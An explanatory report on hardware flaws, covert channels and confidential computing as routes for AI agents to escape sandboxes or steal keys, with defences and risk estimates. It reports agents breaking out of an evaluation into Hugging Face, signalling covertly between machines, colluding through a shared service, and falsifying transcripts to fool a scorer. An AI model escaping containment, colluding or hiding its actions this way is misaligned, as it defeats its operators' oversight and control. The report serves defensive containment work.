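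If the payment service rents a dedicated host, no other customer's agent can time its caches or change bits in its memory. This protects it even against undiscovered flaws, which few other defences do. Dedicated hosts are expensive for small jobs. The one that Shao and colleagues priced on Azure cost about 13 times as much as the shared service. A customer with enough work to fill a machine pays a much smaller premium because little of the hardware sits idle.

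A dedicated host doesn't isolate one customer's agents from each other, because they still share its caches and memory. OpenAI's agents used such shared hardware to pass messages between virtual machines. Tom's Hardware points out that network monitoring would not detect this kind of exchange.

The host also holds secrets. VMScape read a disk encryption key that the host held for its guest, and the attack would work just as well on a machine with only one customer.

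A company therefore has to decide which of its own jobs to run on separate machines. An agent should not share a machine with the agent that checks its work, or with a service that holds long-lived keys. In a large cluster, this separation can waste very little capacity, because the scheduler can still fill every machine and only has to avoid placing certain pairs of jobs together. It is much harder to keep thousands of copies of one agent from signalling to each other, because giving each copy its own machine would waste most of the cluster.

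The software that enforces the agent's restrictions can run on separate hardware. For example, a programmable network card could filter the agent's traffic without sharing the agent's processor. It could also send the traffic in a regular pattern, so the timing of messages carries less information.

Giving each tenant a whole GPU prevents leaks between users of one card and stops a tenant who flips bits in the card's memory from damaging another tenant's model. Any part of the card the tenant doesn't need sits idle, which would be most of it for a model that fits into one of an H100's seven MIG partitions. A dedicated server gives stronger protection, because information can also leak between separate GPUs in one machine.

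### Separate cores, caches and memory

Operators can also keep tenants on the same host but stop them from sharing particular parts of it. Switching off simultaneous multithreading prevents two tenants from using the same core at once, but it can reduce the machine's computing power by up to 30%.

Core scheduling is a more selective defence than turning multithreading off. It leaves multithreading on but lets two jobs share a core only if the operator has marked them as mutually trusted. When no trusted job is ready to share the core, part of its capacity goes unused. A large virtual machine can usually fill both of a core's hardware threads with its own work, so it loses little. A host full of tiny, mutually untrusted sandboxes would lose about as much capacity as it would with multithreading off.

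Neither measure would have stopped L1TF Reloaded, which made the hypervisor load another guest's data while the hypervisor was running on the attacker's core. Jobs that take turns on a core can still detect traces of each other's activity, and jobs on different cores may still share the last-level cache. Core scheduling also depends on how the operator groups jobs. If a company puts all its agents in one group because they have the same owner, any two of them can share a core.

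Some server processors can reserve part of the last-level cache for a tenant. Other tenants then can't push its data out, which makes attacks like the one on Google Cloud Run much harder. But a tenant can't use cache space that is reserved for another tenant and sitting idle, so some programs slow down. A processor also usually supports far fewer partitions than a busy host has sandboxes. Tenants still compete for the connections to memory, too. MIG has a similar limitation on GPUs.

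Partitioning main memory seems to offer the best protection for its overhead among these measures. The Siloz and Citadel systems confine Rowhammer errors to the tenant that causes them, with a small loss of speed or memory. Neither prevents timing leaks, so an operator would still need other defences to protect the payment service's key.

### Clearing state and ending sessions early

When tenants take turns on the same hardware, the operator can clear leftover state between turns. The hypervisor can flush a core's branch predictor and first-level cache, and a GPU driver can wipe one program's working memory before the next program runs. The performance overhead rises with the number of switches, as it does with Linux's flush against VMScape.

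Clearing shared hardware state between tenants' turns doesn't help against a tenant running at the same time, and it can be incomplete, as when Intel's flush left old predictions in place. It also can't hide how long the other tenant's turn lasted, which the *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* attack measures.

Limiting how long a sandbox lives gives an attacker less time. A one-hour limit would have stopped a typical run of L1TF Reloaded, or of GPUThor with error correction on. But the attack on Google Cloud Run took only seconds once the attacker was on the right host, and GPUThor needs about a minute on a card without error correction. An agent that has enough time to do useful work in its sandbox also has enough time for attacks this fast.

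Short sessions also bring an agent into contact with more neighbours. Suppose a scheduler places each session at random on one of 1,000 hosts, and the payment service runs on one of them. An agent with a single eight-hour session has a 0.1% chance of landing beside it. If the operator splits the eight hours into 96 five-minute sessions, the chance of at least one meeting is

1 − (999/1,000)⁹⁶ ≈ 9%

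The agent then has only five minutes with its target, which is too short for a slow attack but long enough for a fast one. Sending the agent back to the same host each time would keep the chance at 0.1%, but might let a slow attack continue across sessions. The right choice depends on which attacks the host's hardware is vulnerable to. Short sessions also add overhead, because each new sandbox has to load its software and files again.

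### Confidential computing

Confidential computing limits what an agent could read if it took over the host, whereas the defences described so far try to stop it from reaching the host or its neighbour. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel sells this as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has offered a version for GPUs since the H100. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave.

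A customer also needs to know that the protected machine is running the right software, which encryption alone doesn't show. The processor therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement of what it has loaded. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as evidence that the enclave ran the code the customer wanted. The payment service's owner could check this statement and hand over the signing key only if it is correct. Attestation doesn't show that the software is free of bugs, and it doesn't cover code that an agent writes later.

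Anthropic hosts a white paper on confidential inference, which applies the technique to language models. Confidential inference can protect users' prompts and answers, the model's weights, or both.

If the payment service on the shared host runs in a confidential virtual machine, an agent that seizes the hypervisor finds encrypted data instead of the key. Protecting the agent this way would mostly hide its memory from its own operator, who may want to monitor the agent. *Airlock* addresses this by running the agent and its supervisor in separate protected virtual machines, so the supervisor can still enforce its rules.

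The processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, so the data are unencrypted in its caches, and a program's memory accesses still affect the speed of other programs on the same hardware. Chip makers typically exclude microarchitectural side channels from their stated security guarantees, although Intel has taken some measures against them. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), from CISPA and Google, write that this leaves developers responsible for preventing such leaks, and that the available methods either work only in particular cases or are too slow for practical use. They built a tool that measures how much a program leaks on AMD's production hardware.

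Good cryptographic libraries already include signing routines whose timing doesn't depend on the key. Doing the same for a whole application is much harder, since it may look up different records for different customers. So an agent confined to its own guest could try the same timing attacks on a confidential payment service as on an ordinary one. An agent that had taken over the hypervisor could also decide when the service runs and watch signals that an ordinary tenant can't see.

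Several attacks on confidential computing need only software. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, followed in 2024 by Heckler and TDXdown against Intel's TDX. It also lists HyperTheft, which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. CacheWarp, Heckler and TDXdown assume that the attacker already controls the hypervisor. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against such an attacker, so these attacks expose serious failures, but an agent would have to escape its guest before it could use them.

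Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate GPU memory and verify GPU code, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). A flaw in Intel's or AMD's TEE can therefore expose a model on an Nvidia GPU, even if the GPU itself works correctly.

### TEE.fail and other physical attacks

Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, the best-known recent attack on confidential computing, in October 2025. An agent could not carry it out by running code. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker has to place a device called an interposer between the computer's processor and its memory. The attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel, according to Schneier on Security.

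The interposer records encrypted data on their way to memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, explains that current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way under the same key. An attacker can therefore recognise when a value repeats without decrypting it, and can work out secrets from the repetitions. Battering RAM, another 2025 attack, also uses an interposer, but makes several memory addresses lead to one physical location.

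The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail device costs under $1,000 and is the first to work on DDR5 servers. Researchers had previously estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The device extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail used this method to run AI jobs outside any TEE while still passing Nvidia's checks.

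A good fix would be to change the encryption every time the processor writes to memory. The consumer version of Intel's SGX enclaves did this and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media.

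The Schneier on Security post says that after the attack, these systems "can no longer be trusted". That is fair when the machine is in the hands of someone the customer doesn't trust, such as a dishonest data centre employee. But an agent in a locked data centre can't install the device, so the attack doesn't show that an agent can read a confidential virtual machine. The physical attack matters for agent containment only because it undermines attestation. Attacking one machine may yield a key that can be used to deceive customers elsewhere, so a company about to send its weights to a remote GPU should also know who owns the building. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar safeguard, in which organisations vouch for their own machines.

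### Detection through hardware counters

Processors count events such as cache misses and wrong branch predictions. Many side-channel attacks cause unusual numbers of these events, which a monitoring program can look for. Unlike the other defences, monitoring doesn't reduce what tenants share, so it works only if someone notices the attack in time.

Attacks are rare, so even a low false alarm rate is a problem. Suppose a cluster runs a million sandboxes a day, ten of which attack a neighbour, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless programs. The detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and 9 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. An operator could not shut down every flagged sandbox, but could move them to separate machines with little disruption to the harmless ones.

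The published record on detection is not encouraging. Google's monitoring missed L1TF Reloaded, and Cloudflare's reacted only after a suspicious program had finished. Detection is probably weakest against two cooperating agents, since they can signal slowly enough to look like ordinary programs and may have only one bit to send.

### What companies say they do

Cloud companies already use several of these defences, such as fixed cores and address-space separation, and sell confidential computing. Google announced confidential machines with H100 GPUs in May 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk. AWS and Microsoft also offer confidential computing for AI.

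Chip makers can look for flaws before customers receive the hardware. Manoharan (2026) writes in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* that Intel will use Claude Mythos Preview to scan its drivers and firmware. Work on the hardware itself is only "exploratory", which fits AI's much stronger record in software.

OpenAI has described its changes in the most detail, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise. The company also removed shared services that could be vulnerable, and acknowledges "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing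 power as the model activity it covers. Because this monitoring examines the models' actions and internal activity, it might reveal an agent planning a hardware attack even if the chip's counters looked normal.

In October, OpenAI also moved all training of its most advanced models from the live internet to a stored copy of the web. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that complete isolation is not yet possible because tests need some outside connections. Taking a cluster offline makes it much harder to get a stolen key out, but it does not stop one agent from reading a neighbouring agent's key.

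OpenAI then had its own agents test the new defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. After some of them signalled between virtual machines through hardware timing, OpenAI added monitoring for such channels. Monitoring alone leaves the channel open, so it is still safer to run an agent and its checker on different machines. OpenAI says its agents found no easy way to escape that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

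### Security levels for model weights

Most published guidance for AI companies is about preventing the theft of model weights. The best-known framework is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts and defined five security levels. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes level 1 as protection against amateurs and level 3 as protection against cybercrime groups or insiders. Level 5 is for a company that is a government's priority target.

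Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and side channels are a small part of these. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists side channels and the signals that equipment gives off as routes to the weights. For the highest security levels, RAND calls for completely isolated networks and hardware that decrypts weights only inside a secure chip and never lets them leave it unencrypted. SecurityWeek reports RAND's view that some of these measures could take five years to put in place.

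The *SL5 Standard*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, sets out what level 5 might require in practice. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. They would keep weights in enclaves, meaning separate parts of an already isolated network that run only tested and signed code. AI models would run their experiments outside these enclaves, so an agent's improvised code would never share a machine with the weights. This separation protects the weights from hardware flaws, including unknown ones.

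The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At a hypothetical limit of a million bits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to get out, even if every other defence had failed, but a 256-bit key would take less than a millisecond. The draft doesn't specify a rate, and it says the method works only if the weights are much larger than the data the enclave has to send out.

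Bandwidth limits are a good defence for model weights, but short secrets are harder to protect this way, and AI companies have valuable ones besides keys. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the ideas and techniques behind a model, some of which can be explained in a brief conversation. Even a fairly slow covert channel could leak a page describing such an idea in under a minute. Bandwidth limits are therefore a poor defence for research ideas, which agents that do research need to read.

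Thiergart and colleagues also want each AI chip to control access to its own memory, so that even a compromised host could not read the weights. They warn that such features take years to develop, so companies have to ask chip makers for them early. Their draft includes no measures specific to misaligned AI, but they expect considerable overlap with the defences against governments. That seems right for hardware flaws, since keeping untrusted code away from secrets works the same way whoever wrote it. The overlap is smaller for covert channels between agents, because a defence built to stop theft may not stop two agents from agreeing to approve each other's work.

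### Which defences address which flaws

The table lists a dedicated host as a defence against other customers. To protect a company's agents from each other, each agent would need its own machine.

| Flaw | Defences that address it | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of shared processor caches | Dedicated host; cache partitions; code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets | Competition for memory, if the host is shared |
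| Spectre-class leaks from host to guest | Processor patches; keeping keys off the host | Variants that the patches don't cover |
| L1TF-type leaks between guests | Dedicated host; unaffected processors; keeping guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach | The hypervisor's own data; new flaws of the same type |
| Rowhammer in server memory | Dedicated host; separate memory regions; PRAC, with ECC as a second layer | Errors within one tenant's own region |
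| Rowhammer in GPU memory | One tenant per GPU; ECC together with the IOMMU | Silent errors; bugs in the GPU's driver |
| Data left in GPU memory | Clearing memory between programs | Devices whose owners haven't enabled the fix |
| Timing leaks on a shared GPU | One tenant per GPU; MIG, in part | Links between GPUs; the host's memory |
| Covert channels between agents | Separate machines; monitoring, in part | Any connection the agents are allowed to use |
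| Reading memory after a host takeover | Confidential computing | Side channels; software flaws in the TEE |
| Interposers such as TEE.fail's | Locks, guards and inspection | Dishonest staff; attestation keys stolen elsewhere |

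## Whether hardware flaws add to the risk when software escapes are easier

Defences against hardware flaws take money and engineering time that a company could spend on its software. AI agents have so far escaped mainly through bugs and configuration mistakes, so it isn't obvious that an operator should worry much about the processor. The argument for concern has five premises:

1. The agent runs native code, meaning instructions that the processor executes directly, on hardware it shares with others.
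2. The hardware has a flaw that an attacker could use there.
3. The agent can exploit that flaw on that machine.
4. Something valuable is within reach.
5. The hardware route is worth taking over the agent's other routes.

If any premise is false for a particular attack, that attack adds nothing to the risk. An operator therefore only has to make sure that one premise stays false.

### Shared hardware, usable flaws, ability and targets

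Many agents never run native code on a shared machine. A customer-service agent may only look up orders through a few fixed functions, and a company can put a riskier agent on a dedicated host. But coding and research agents have to run programs to be useful. *SideKernel* notes that AWS's Lambda and Fargate run code in microVMs, as do the commercial agent-sandbox services E2B and Vercel Sandbox. All of these still run the agent's code on the host's processor. Restricting the programming language doesn't rule out side-channel attacks either, as the Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers showed.

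Good providers patch known flaws, and most published attacks need particular chips or settings, so any given attack will probably fail on any given host. However, VMScape and L1TF Reloaded worked on hosts with the standard protections active, and no update can repair the memory modules that Phoenix attacked. Covert channels hardly need a flaw, because ordinary competition for a cache is enough to create one.

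*Airlock* is designed to withstand an agent that has taken over its own guest's kernel, but Abdollahi and colleagues still have to assume that the processor and its firmware provide their stated guarantees.

Whether an agent could carry out such an attack is more doubtful, because no public test shows an AI system stealing data from an uncooperative stranger on a busy cloud. The agents in OpenAI's October tests were cooperating, yet their channels were slow even though OpenAI had given them source code, configuration details and material on vulnerabilities, according to Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

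An agent could have some of this help in practice. The source code of Firecracker and QEMU is public, and a research agent inside an AI company may be able to read the company's configuration files for its work. Even a slow channel is enough to leak a short secret. The lack of a public demonstration is decent evidence that today's agents can't carry out these attacks, but it is weak evidence about next year's agents.

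An operator can keep valuable data off any host that runs agents, so that even a perfect attack gains little. This takes discipline, because companies keep giving agents more to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. It predicts that the possible damage will grow as agents gain abilities and access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

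An agent that already holds powerful credentials can do serious harm without exploiting a hardware flaw, so such flaws are also less of a concern when an agent has more access. They matter most when the agent has few permissions and its neighbour has many, as with the coding agent beside the payment service.

### Whether an agent would choose the hardware route

The case against spending much on hardware is that agents have easier ways out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests built around known weaknesses in container systems, and reports that Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every test. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents left an evaluation environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws and exposed credentials.

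Software attacks also cost little, at about $1 each for many attempts on SandboxEscapeBench. An agent that escapes from a container may control the whole host, whereas L1TF Reloaded took 14 hours on average to steal one key. If an operator has both a badly configured container and a processor with a known leak, the container is the more urgent problem.

However, SandboxEscapeBench can't show that software escapes are easier than hardware attacks, because it doesn't test hardware attacks. Marchand and colleagues left out hypervisor escapes and hardware side channels, the latter because they considered them unsuitable for standardised tests. They also planted the weaknesses and ran the tests without security monitoring. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of what agents choose, since nobody told them to leave, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the software had contained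 them.

In the Trail of Bits test, the agent tried a hardware flaw before it searched the source code for new bugs. This was a single test on a machine with its protections off, but it suggests that agents don't necessarily try hardware flaws last.

#### Hardware as the remaining route

Those who take hardware more seriously argue that it will matter more as software improves. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of escaping through software and, independently, a 5% chance of escaping through hardware. (These numbers are invented.) Its chance of escaping by at least one route is

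1 − (0.40 × 0.95) = 62%

so the hardware flaw adds only 2 percentage points. If the operator then reduces the software risk to 2%, the total becomes

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9%

and the hardware flaw accounts for 4.9 of those points. The flaw is no worse than before, but it now makes up most of the remaining risk.

OpenAI has begun to harden its software in this way, with stronger sandboxes and two layers of network controls. But agents in its October tests still escaped from hardened virtual machines, so software is still far from being the harder way to escape.

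Hardware may never become the main escape route if more capable agents keep finding ways out through software. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. But the same agents would presumably get better at hardware attacks too. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls for standards that would stop models from being motivated to cheat. Reducing that motivation would help against both software and hardware attacks.

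#### Slow repairs

Hardware usually takes longer to fix than software. On July 5, OpenAI staff found evidence that a server had been compromised and took it offline the same day, and a rebuilt server was running by the next day. But the memory modules that Phoenix attacked may stay in use for another decade.

In practice, the difference between repairing software and hardware flaws is smaller. Agents got through the rebuilt server within two days by using a different flaw, so the quick repair delayed them only briefly. Providers can also block many processor flaws with software updates, as Linux did with VMScape. Slow repair is therefore a strong reason to think that Rowhammer adds to the risk, but only a moderate reason to think that Spectre does.

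#### Few traces in ordinary logs

Ordinary security logs record events such as logins, file changes and network connections, and a timing attack may cause none of these. *Airlock* can keep tamper-proof records of an agent's file and network operations, but not a complete record of the agent's calculations, where a timing attack would take place.

Attacks through software often leave clearer signs. OpenAI reports that monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of OpenAI's models in July. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detection. Failed attacks can also be conspicuous. The sandbox crashed in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed attempts on SandboxEscapeBench.

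An agent that wants to avoid detection might therefore prefer a hardware route. Some agents have already tried to hide what they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This is evidence that agents may conceal cheating, but only weak evidence that they would choose the way out of a sandbox that is hardest to detect.

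Hardware attacks can be noticed, too. Rowhammer can crash machines, and an unexpected login with a stolen key may reveal the theft. An agent's reasoning may also reveal its plans before it acts. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Clear traces don't help much if nobody acts on them. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. A company with this problem would gain more from better incident response than from new detectors for cache attacks.

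Most operators should therefore spend most of their security budget on software defences for now. Ignoring hardware would still be a mistake, because some of the cheapest defences work against both kinds of attack. For example, if the payment service runs on a separate machine, an agent that takes over its own host through a kernel bug still can't directly read the service's memory. Repairing sandboxes also doesn't stop covert channels, which two agents can use without escaping.

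### Four settings

How well the argument holds depends on where the agent runs. The table gives rough judgements for four settings, each with competent but not exceptional security.

| Premise | Public code-execution service | Training fleet | Shared GPU cloud | Single-tenant cluster with model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native code on shared hardware | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weakest |
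| A usable flaw | Moderate | Strong for covert channels | Weakest on HBM cards | Moderate |
| Ability to exploit it | Weakest | Strong for covert channels | Moderate | Moderate |
| A valuable target | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Worth taking over other routes | Moderate | Weakest | Moderate | Moderate |

A public code-execution service is designed to run strangers' programs side by side. Its customers may hold valuable secrets, and the hardware may be an attacker's only connection to another customer. The attacker is also more likely to be a malicious customer than an agent acting on its own. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from its public product. Such safeguards don't stop a customer who brings a different model.

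The weakest premise is that an agent could carry out such an attack. The host is busy and probably patched, the session may end within hours, and the scheduler chooses which workloads share the host. Human specialists have nevertheless succeeded against two Google services, at least after they were on the right host. Customers can rely on these difficulties only while agents remain less skilled than those specialists.

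In a training fleet, one company runs many agents on nearly identical hosts. Agents have shown that they can signal through shared hardware when asked, but they have had no reason to do so otherwise. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service, which was much easier to use than a cache.

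OpenAI has since removed that service from the environment. If a company closes every such connection, hardware may be the only way left for its agents to communicate, and what is now the weakest premise in this setting could become one of the strongest. A fleet operator should therefore reassess its hardware each time it closes a software route.

Customers of a shared GPU cloud run their own code on the GPU, which the GPU attacks require. On cards with HBM, the weakest premise in the argument that hardware flaws add to the risk is that a usable flaw is present, because the GPU Rowhammer attacks have all failed on them and the known timing leaks reveal little. On some workstation cards with ECC switched off, the flaw is well established. So the argument could be weak for one card and very strong for another offered by the same cloud company.

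A single-tenant cluster that holds model weights has the most valuable target of the four. If the company keeps agents' improvised code off the machines that store or use the weights, the agents no longer share hardware with the target, and their abilities matter much less. The danger is that the company will make exceptions. For example, it may let research agents use idle machines at night because leaving them unused is expensive. Even then, a key that unlocks the weights would be a more realistic target for a timing attack than the weights themselves.

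### Why multiplying guesses misleads

Estimating the overall risk by multiplying a probability for each premise can make it look reassuringly small. For example, invented values of 90%, 50%, 20%, 50% and 10% give 0.45%.

This multiplication is correct only if each number is the chance that a premise holds given that all the earlier ones do. People who guess the numbers separately tend to forget this condition, which matters here because the agent's ability affects several premises. A more capable agent can use flaws that a weaker one can't, is more likely to make them work on an unfamiliar machine, and has more reason to try the hardware route because it takes less effort. The operator's habits also affect several premises, since a company that leaves its machines unpatched may also be careless about where it stores keys.

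Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is highly capable. If it is, the premises about a usable flaw, the ability to exploit it and the choice of route each have a 90% chance of holding. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. (These numbers are invented too.) Averaged over both cases, each premise has an 18% chance, and multiplying the three averages gives about 0.6%. Calculating the two cases separately gives

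0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 7.4%

which is nearly 13 times as high. Almost all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the agent is highly capable, and the averages hide this.

The multiplied figure also covers only one route. If an agent could try 50 independent routes, each with a hypothetical 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works would be about 40%. Recent models do try many routes. OpenAI describes a persistent model that often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. In SandboxEscapeBench, models found four ways out that Marchand and colleagues had not intended.

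Closing one route can make an agent more likely to try another, which a fixed probability for each route can't capture. In OpenAI's tests, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. Yet this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the shared message board, presumably because agents looked for other options when the intended approach failed.

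Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of succeeding with a hardware attack. If their attempts were independent, at least one agent would almost certainly succeed. But if the 1% is the chance that the company's processors have a usable flaw, either every agent has a vulnerable machine or none does, and the chance that any agent succeeds stays at 1% however many try.

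Real fleets are probably somewhere in between, and communication between agents makes the calculation even harder. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Taking such risks could be particularly useful in hardware research, where a failed experiment may crash the machine. One agent could lose its session to learn something about the hardware that the others can use.

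Assuming that the agent is highly capable and asking which premise would still fail is more useful than estimating a single overall percentage. If the payment service's key is on a different machine from the agent, even a highly skilled agent can't reach it through shared caches or memory. But if the key is safe only because today's agents find hardware attacks difficult, the operator will have to repeat the assessment with every new model.
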